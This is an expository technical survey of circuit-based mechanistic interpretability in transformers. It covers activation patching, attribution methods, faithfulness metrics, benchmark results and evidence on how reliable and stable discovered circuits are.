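# Reliability and scalability limits of circuit-based mechanistic interpretability

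## What is a circuit, and how is one found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, using its weights and internal values. Nobody can yet do this for a whole language model, so researchers usually pick one narrow thing the model does well, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network responsible. That part, with the connections inside it, is a circuit. The idea comes from research on image-recognition networks, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

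### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. Each token of the prompt starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's residual stream into logits.

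Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs, add to each token's stream. An attention head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. It compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and takes most from the tokens that match best. Separate weights determine what it copies. An MLP is a feed-forward layer of neurons that works on one token at a time.

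Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the input to any component is the sum of everything added before it, and the model can be drawn as a graph. A node is one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. An edge is the path by which one component's output reaches another, and it can skip any number of layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to produce a particular behaviour.

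Researchers differ on how strictly they define a circuit. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest subgraph that behaves like the full model on the task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say they typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call any sparse subgraph a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that a circuit then depends partly on the method used to find it.

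### Activation patching

The best-known circuit concerns indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

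The basic tool for finding the responsible components is activation patching. It needs two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in the respect under study. For the sentence above, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". No name is now repeated, and the model has little reason to prefer Mary to John. The procedure, much as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets it out, takes three runs:

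1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the value of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note how far the logit difference has fallen.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's value with its saved clean value. Let everything downstream recompute, and see how much of the logit difference comes back.

Repeating the third run for every component gives a map of where the relevant information sits.

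One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a clean value ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, whereas inserting a corrupted one ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two heads together, corrupting either one destroys it, so noising finds both. Denoising misses them, because restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back. If either head is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

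The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching only picks up components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the two names throughout, so that the sentence opens "When John and Mary" and Mary is the giver, changes who the indirect object is but still puts it first, so patching traces the name's identity but not its position. Replacing all the names with new ones should pick up every relevant component. Patching will never pick up a component that only registers that the text is in English, since both prompts are in English.

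Path patching is a finer version of the tool that works on edges. It changes a head's output only in the input to a chosen later component, while the rest of the model receives the original value. This distinguishes a head that affects the model's output directly from one that acts through another head.

Patching is closely related to ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. The component's value is usually replaced in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a collection of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, which is the same as noising. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on an earlier one having its usual average value. They instead used means over sentences with the same grammar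 but three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a head is outputting a name but removes which name it is. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resample ablation, citing the argument that both zeros and means push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

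A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this, and they sort the heads into seven types.

| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" into the stream of the next word |
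| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Pick up the signal of repetition and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
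| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits and found a few late heads with large effects. Three of these, which they called name movers, raised the score of the correct name. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the correct name's score. The researchers speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes, but they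 did not test this.

To find what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, the researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries. This identified four heads in the middle layers, called the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and position has the larger effect. Tracing the circuit one step further back, the researchers found the heads that detect the repeated name.

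Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup heads, had compensated for the loss. This redundancy is a problem for the whole method, because a component can matter a good deal in normal operation and still look dispensable when removed.

If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary a second time raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

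Their account covers only attention heads. They left the MLP layers running as normal, and when they ablated every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues split this kind of project into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the last step. Researchers still have to work out separately what each remaining component does.

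ACDC starts with the complete graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much further the model's output distribution drifts from the original. If the added drift is below a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

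The drawback is that ACDC requires many runs of the model, one for each test. It visits each edge once, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this appears to be a mistake.

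Attribution patching avoids them by estimating every effect at once. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient at each component, meaning how fast the metric would change if that component's value moved slightly. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean values, and the result estimates what patching would have done:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

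The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. Syed and colleagues applied it to edges and kept the highest-scoring ones, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The approximation can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

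Attribution patching can misjudge a component's effect because a gradient describes only small changes around the clean value. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of a component's activation until the activation reaches 3, then stays flat. Let the activation be 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Actual patching would lower the logit difference by 2, but the slope at 5 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect and leaves the component out of the circuit.

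Hanna and colleagues fix this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. At five evenly spaced points in the example (1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5), the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change of −4 gives an estimated drop of 1.6, which is much closer to the true drop. EAP-IG itself blends the two prompts at the model's input and computes the activations from that blend, but the principle is the same. Five steps are usually enough, so it takes a few times as much computation as EAP.

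The gain varies by task. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet are"), EAP's circuits were useless until they held 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG avoided the problem. On the indirect-object task, both methods stalled at about 60% of the model's performance when scored by logit difference, whereas circuits built from true patching effects soon passed 80%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found EAP-IG the best method on average in *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and several models. Exact patching of every edge did not always score best. It tests each edge alone, and the effect of removing a thousand edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

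### Measuring faithfulness

Percentages like these come from a measure called faithfulness. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces everything outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and records the metric m, usually the logit difference. The score places that result on a scale between the corrupted model and the intact one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full) − m(corrupted))

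For example, a full model might have a logit difference of 4.0. Corrupting every component lowers it to −1.0, so the model now gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. With only the circuit intact, the difference is 3.0. The circuit recovers 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0 of a possible 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0, a faithfulness of 0.8.

An empty circuit scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. Scores above 1 are also possible. For example, a circuit that omits the negative name movers may outperform the full model. Older figures may use a different definition. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance, but this figure is the plain ratio of the two logit differences, with no corrupted baseline. In the worked example, the plain ratio would be 0.75.

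The score also depends on the circuit's size, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the resulting curve by the area under it, which is larger for circuits that perform well, and by the area between the curve and 1, which grows when a circuit performs either worse or better than the full model.

### Neurons, superposition and learned features

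Heads and whole MLP layers are coarse units. The single neuron is the obvious finer unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its internal space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in tiny networks. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important concepts if all five were often present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them.

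Researchers try to undo the overlap by training a second network on the first. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's values from a much larger set of directions, called learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A transcoder has the same design, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation as well as describe its state (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Learned features can serve as the nodes of a circuit or of an attribution graph, which charts how features influence one another on a single prompt.

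Whatever units a circuit is made of, finding one does not establish that it is the right one. The usual evidence is a high faithfulness score, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in how faithfulness is measured often shift the score significantly. Nearly all of this work also examines one model at a time, which leaves open how well its findings transfer to other models. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) could partly predict the important components of a larger model from those of a smaller related one, but the results weakened as the gap in size grew. Safety was part of the original motivation for this work, and Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse-engineering transformers might explain harmful behaviour and even help anticipate it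 in models not yet built. It is an open question whether circuits can support claims of that kind.

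## Does a high faithfulness score show that a circuit is right?

A high faithfulness score is not enough to show that a circuit is right. It is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but only on average over one set of prompts and with one method of switching off the rest of the model. A circuit should also be necessary, meaning that the model can no longer do the task without it. Researchers also call this completeness, because a circuit fails the test if it leaves out something that can do the same job. Finally, a circuit should be minimal, with no unnecessary parts.

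### How a circuit can pass one test and fail another

Suppose four components of a small network contribute to the logit difference. On the clean prompt, A adds 4, C adds 1 and D subtracts 1. B is a backup that reads A's output and makes up any shortfall from 4, so it normally adds nothing. On the corrupted prompt, all four output 0. The full network's logit difference on the clean prompt is therefore 4 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 4.

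| Circuit | Score with only the circuit intact | Score with only the circuit removed | Can a part go without loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | No |
| B | 4 | 4 | No |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | Yes, B |

All three circuits have a faithfulness of 1. The circuit consisting of B alone is wrong, since B does nothing when the network runs normally and starts working only because the test switches off A. No circuit in this network passes all three tests of sufficiency, necessity and minimality. A alone fails only the necessity test, and A with B fails only the minimality test.

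No row includes C or D, which makes no difference on this prompt because they cancel. On another prompt, C might add 3 while D still subtracts 1. The full network would then score 6, but the circuit A would still score 4.

Real models do contain backups, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and they can make ablation results misleading in both directions. In the invented network, ablating either A or B alone does not reduce performance, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would discard both. Removing them together reveals the mistake, but a large model has far too many pairs to test them all, let alone larger groups. It takes less compute to measure what each component adds to the output in a normal run, where nothing has been removed for later components to compensate for.

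### The score depends on the ablation

Three papers from 2024 weakened confidence in published faithfulness scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices involved in testing faithfulness, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate a component at every token position or only at those where the circuit excludes it. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

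They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges, but they got their 87% score by ablating nodes, using mean values at specific tokens. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific tokens instead, to match that description, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when they ablated at every token, and also when they used values from another prompt instead of means. Across the combinations of these methods, scores ranged from above 100% to below 0%, where the circuit favors the wrong name.

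Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging first and then dividing gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first would have given them a substantially higher figure and shown how much the scores varied between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero.

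The choice of ablation partly defines the task, rather than only affecting how well a search finds a single true circuit. Miller and colleagues checked this on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. One of these models outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses the input only to learn each token's position. Position is the same in every prompt of a given length, so the edge from the input to the head appears unnecessary when its value is swapped for one from another prompt. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information and makes the edge appear essential. Three search algorithms had seemed to fall short on these models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined using the same ablation as the search. For the indirect-object circuit,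 zero ablation tests for the components that make the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation preserves that behavior.

Mueller and colleagues responded in their 2025 benchmark, MIB, by giving every prompt a fixed corrupted partner. This makes scores comparable between methods, but the chosen partner may not be right for every question.

### Inputs on which circuits fail

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases. They took three published circuits: the indirect-object circuit, the "greater-than" circuit that completes a span of years, and one that completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. For each they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, a million pairs in all. On every pair they measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when two probability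 distributions match and grows as they differ.

The indirect-object circuit averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. In the worst prompt, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model continued with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". Six of the ten worst cases were sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four all involved a basketball, so romantic contexts can't explain all ten cases.

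This was a harsh test, because the corrupted prompt could involve a different place and object from the clean one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice on the grounds that the published explanation of the circuit gives no role to places or objects. They also report much milder results with matched prompts, which the original work used.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
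|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit does well here, producing permissible years even in its ten worst matched cases. The indirect-object circuit does well on average with matched prompts, but its worst case is 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one failure, the prompt describes Jacob giving a necklace to someone, and the circuit outputs "Jacob" with more confidence than the model assigns to the right answer, "Stephen".

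Sampling can put an upper bound on how common such failures are, but it can't rule them out. The researchers calculated that 1,282 independent samples are enough to bound the 95th percentile of the divergence from above with 95% confidence, but this bound doesn't cover the remaining 5% of inputs. They suggested building worst-case checks into the search for circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan have since done this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), using proofs instead of samples, though only for small image networks.

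### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the three properties into statistical tests. For sufficiency, the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the inputs. For necessity, the score of the model that remains after removing the circuit should be independent of the original model's score. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and records how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives the typical change from removing an unnecessary edge. An edge of the real circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

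Shi and colleagues ran the three tests on six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the necessity and minimality tests, and the Python circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, the only two from GPT-2 small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

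A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail the sufficiency test, although most researchers would be very happy with such a circuit. Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pass on either of the first two tests only means that the data did not show a difference, and the researchers did not study how often a bad circuit passes.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a less strict comparison with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are clearly not arbitrary subsets. In the matching test for necessity, removing either circuit under one common ablation did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

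Later work has sharpened the idea of minimality. Testing edges or components one at a time is not enough, as Hadad and colleagues show with a tiny network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The first two terms cancel, so the third does all the work. But removing either of the first two by itself gives a wrong answer, and a search that tries single removals will keep all three. They call such a circuit locally minimal. A subset-minimal circuit stays correct under no removal at all, of one part or several, and a cardinally minimal one is the smallest correct circuit that exists. ACDC and similar greedy searches do not in general reach even subset-minimality.

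### When the gradient shortcut goes wrong

A circuit can also be wrong because the search never gave the right components a fair chance. In large models, researchers usually rank components by attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out where the estimate goes astray. If patching changes a component's value by δ, then

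true effect = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + smaller terms

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Take a metric equal to the square of a component's value, and let patching raise that value from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2 × 2 = 4. The curvature is also 2, which makes the second term ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 and closes the gap. In a real model the component's value is a vector and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian.

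The relevant curvature is that of everything downstream of the component, whereas earlier corrections were based on nonlinearity near the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the two quantities differ by a factor of 2 to 66 and are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local quantity gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

Their diagnostic is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In the example, this ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

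The correction is to add the second term. This needs one more backward pass and takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching, because the computation never has to write out the whole Hessian. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

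| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The gains on the first two rows are large. One step overshoots badly on Pythia-410M, and the correction barely helps on factual recall. One step also fails on a component whose effect has levelled off, because the slope and curvature are both zero there. The diagnosis still flags such a component, because Zhang and Wang treat a first term of zero as unreliable.

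One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, low enough for many searches to drop it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Attribution patching had already found 19 of the top 20 heads on this task, though, and the corrected scores found all 20. The gain was bigger on the greater-than task, where the share of the top five heads recovered rose from 70% to 83%. Zhang and Wang note that better estimates do not by themselves make a circuit complete or minimal.

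### What the MIB benchmark measures

MIB compares search methods on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit circuits to a leaderboard with a private test set, which for the indirect-object task uses names absent from the public data. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, so that they can check edges against those in that circuit.

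The other models have no known correct circuit to check against, so MIB relies on the two areas that summarise the faithfulness curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 2, the CPR of 2 would be excellent but the CMD of 1 would be terrible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining what the model actually does.

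*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying components with negative effects. These components have high absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Each score is an area over the proportion of edges kept, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for nine-tenths of the range it covers. Neither score tests whether the circuit is necessary for the model's behaviour.

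The original 2025 comparison favoured EAP-IG, along with methods that learn which edges to mask. Newer attribution methods have since beaten those results in some settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear operations. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings, none of which used Llama. For GPT-2 small on indirect objects, CMD fell from 0.032 with EAP-IG to 0.025 with the correction. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on the same task, where EAP-IG had the best CPR and plain EAP had the best CMD. Neither paper compares RelP with the five-step correction, so these results don't show which is better overall.

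### Circuits with proofs

All these tests try a finite number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network across a continuous range of either. For input robustness, they prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every slightly altered version of a given image. For patching robustness, they keep the image fixed and prove that the circuit's output stays within tolerance when the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on a range of inputs. This directly answers Miller and colleagues' complaint, because the result does not depend on one choice of replacement value within that range.

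To get a proof, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that outputs both results. They then use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, to check whether the two results can ever differ by more than the tolerance. The search works much like ACDC, but it removes a component only if the verifier can still certify the remaining circuit.

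They also used ordinary zero and mean patching to find circuits in the same networks and checked those circuits for patching robustness. The certified circuits score 100% by construction.

| Image network | Components in the network | Average size of certified circuit | Robust, found by zero patching | Robust, found by mean patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% |
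| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 8 filters | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% |

About half of the conventional circuits fail, and the certified ones are no larger on average than those they replace. Combining the two guarantees also means that adding components can never break a circuit, provided that the proof covers every mixture of values the outside components could take. Moving one of those components into the circuit only gives it a value that the proof already covered. Under that condition, the simple greedy search is certain to end at a subset-minimal circuit.

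These networks are tiny, and none is a language model. Each circuit covers only three images. On CIFAR-10, a certified search took about an hour and a half on average, compared with a fraction of a second for zero patching, and it barely simplified the network, keeping 66 of the 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve. Stronger guarantees also require bigger circuits. When they made the range of altered MNIST images five times as wide, the average input-robust circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons.

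## Would a second search find the same circuit?

A second search probably would not find the same circuit, if "the same" means having the same edges. When researchers repeat a search with a different sample of prompts for the same task, a quarter or more of the circuit's edges often change. There is evidence for three possible explanations: the search is noisy, the model does the task in more than one way, or many sets of edges describe one computation equally well.

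Most of these comparisons use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is 72/128, or about 0.56. An index of 0.8 would take 89 shared edges.

### Searching again with different prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers want its average effect over every prompt that counts as the task, but they only have a sample of those prompts, so they average over the sample and keep the edges with the highest averages.

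An edge's measured effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, the fast gradient estimate, it was often larger than the average. When the standard deviation equals the average, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves an uncertainty of about 10% in each score. Two edges whose true averages are 5% apart will therefore often swap ranks, and if the cut-off falls between them, one replaces the other in the circuit.

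To see how much this matters, they repeated the search on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In one test they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (bootstrapping). In the others they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The error in the last column is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

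| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The gap between the first two rows is odd, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the specific edges, but a mechanism that holds up on new data should also hold up under a bootstrap. The last row averages over fewer tasks because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, which they did not paraphrase.

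Stability was worse in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and it also depended on the search settings. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, a 10-edge circuit from one configuration of EAP-IG shared only three edges with a 28-edge circuit from another. The indirect-object circuits in the same model differed just as much, but they were all poor circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can infer little from them about the stability of good circuits.

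Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstraps. Their own average is well below that threshold. They add that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its minor edges vary between bootstraps.

### What a better search can fix

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance: variance from resampling the data, variance from rephrasing the prompts, and variance in a circuit's score from one prompt to another. The paper's new search method, CEAP, reduces only the resampling variance.

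CEAP is a small change to EAP-IG, which multiplies a component's average slope by its total change. CEAP multiplies the slope at each step between the two prompts by the change over that step, then adds up the results. The two methods can give different results when a component changes more in some steps than in others.

In a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' counterexample, the input moves in three equal steps. Component A rises by 1, then 3, then 1, and the output's slope with respect to A is 1, then 0, then 1. Component B rises by 1 at each step, with a slope of 1 throughout. Multiplying each rise by its slope and adding the results gives the true effects, which are 2 for A and 3 for B. EAP-IG instead multiplies A's average slope of 2/3 by its total rise of 5 and gets 3.3, which wrongly ranks A above B. CEAP gets both effects right. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks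 components correctly when their effects simply add up, though in a real network they often don't.

The researchers tested CEAP on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

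Unfaithfulness can vary widely between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues measure it as the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. On one prompt it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges, and it rose to around 80 when they made the circuit bigger. They consider such scores largely harmless, because the faithfulness score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, which is sometimes close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021, the difference is only 0.02 but the unfaithfulness is 20. If the effects are 0.40 and 0.36, the difference is twice as large but the unfaithfulness is only 0.1.

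Prompts with weak effects do badly for another reason. Most of the extra contribution in a strong effect comes from the top few edges, so when the effect is weak, the other edges account for more of the total and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to add up the effects over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object circuit. This explanation doesn't cover the failures found by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who used KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's effect.

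### Does rephrasing the prompt change the circuit?

Wu and colleagues think rephrasing is the hard case, because a model may use different circuits for different templates (sentence frames such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]"). They searched for a separate subject–verb agreement circuit in GPT-2 small on each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

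This is hard to reconcile with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrasing. The difference may arise partly because they build each circuit from a whole dataset, which averages away differences between prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts. The size of the paraphrase presumably matters too, since changing a few words alters a sentence less than changing its grammar.

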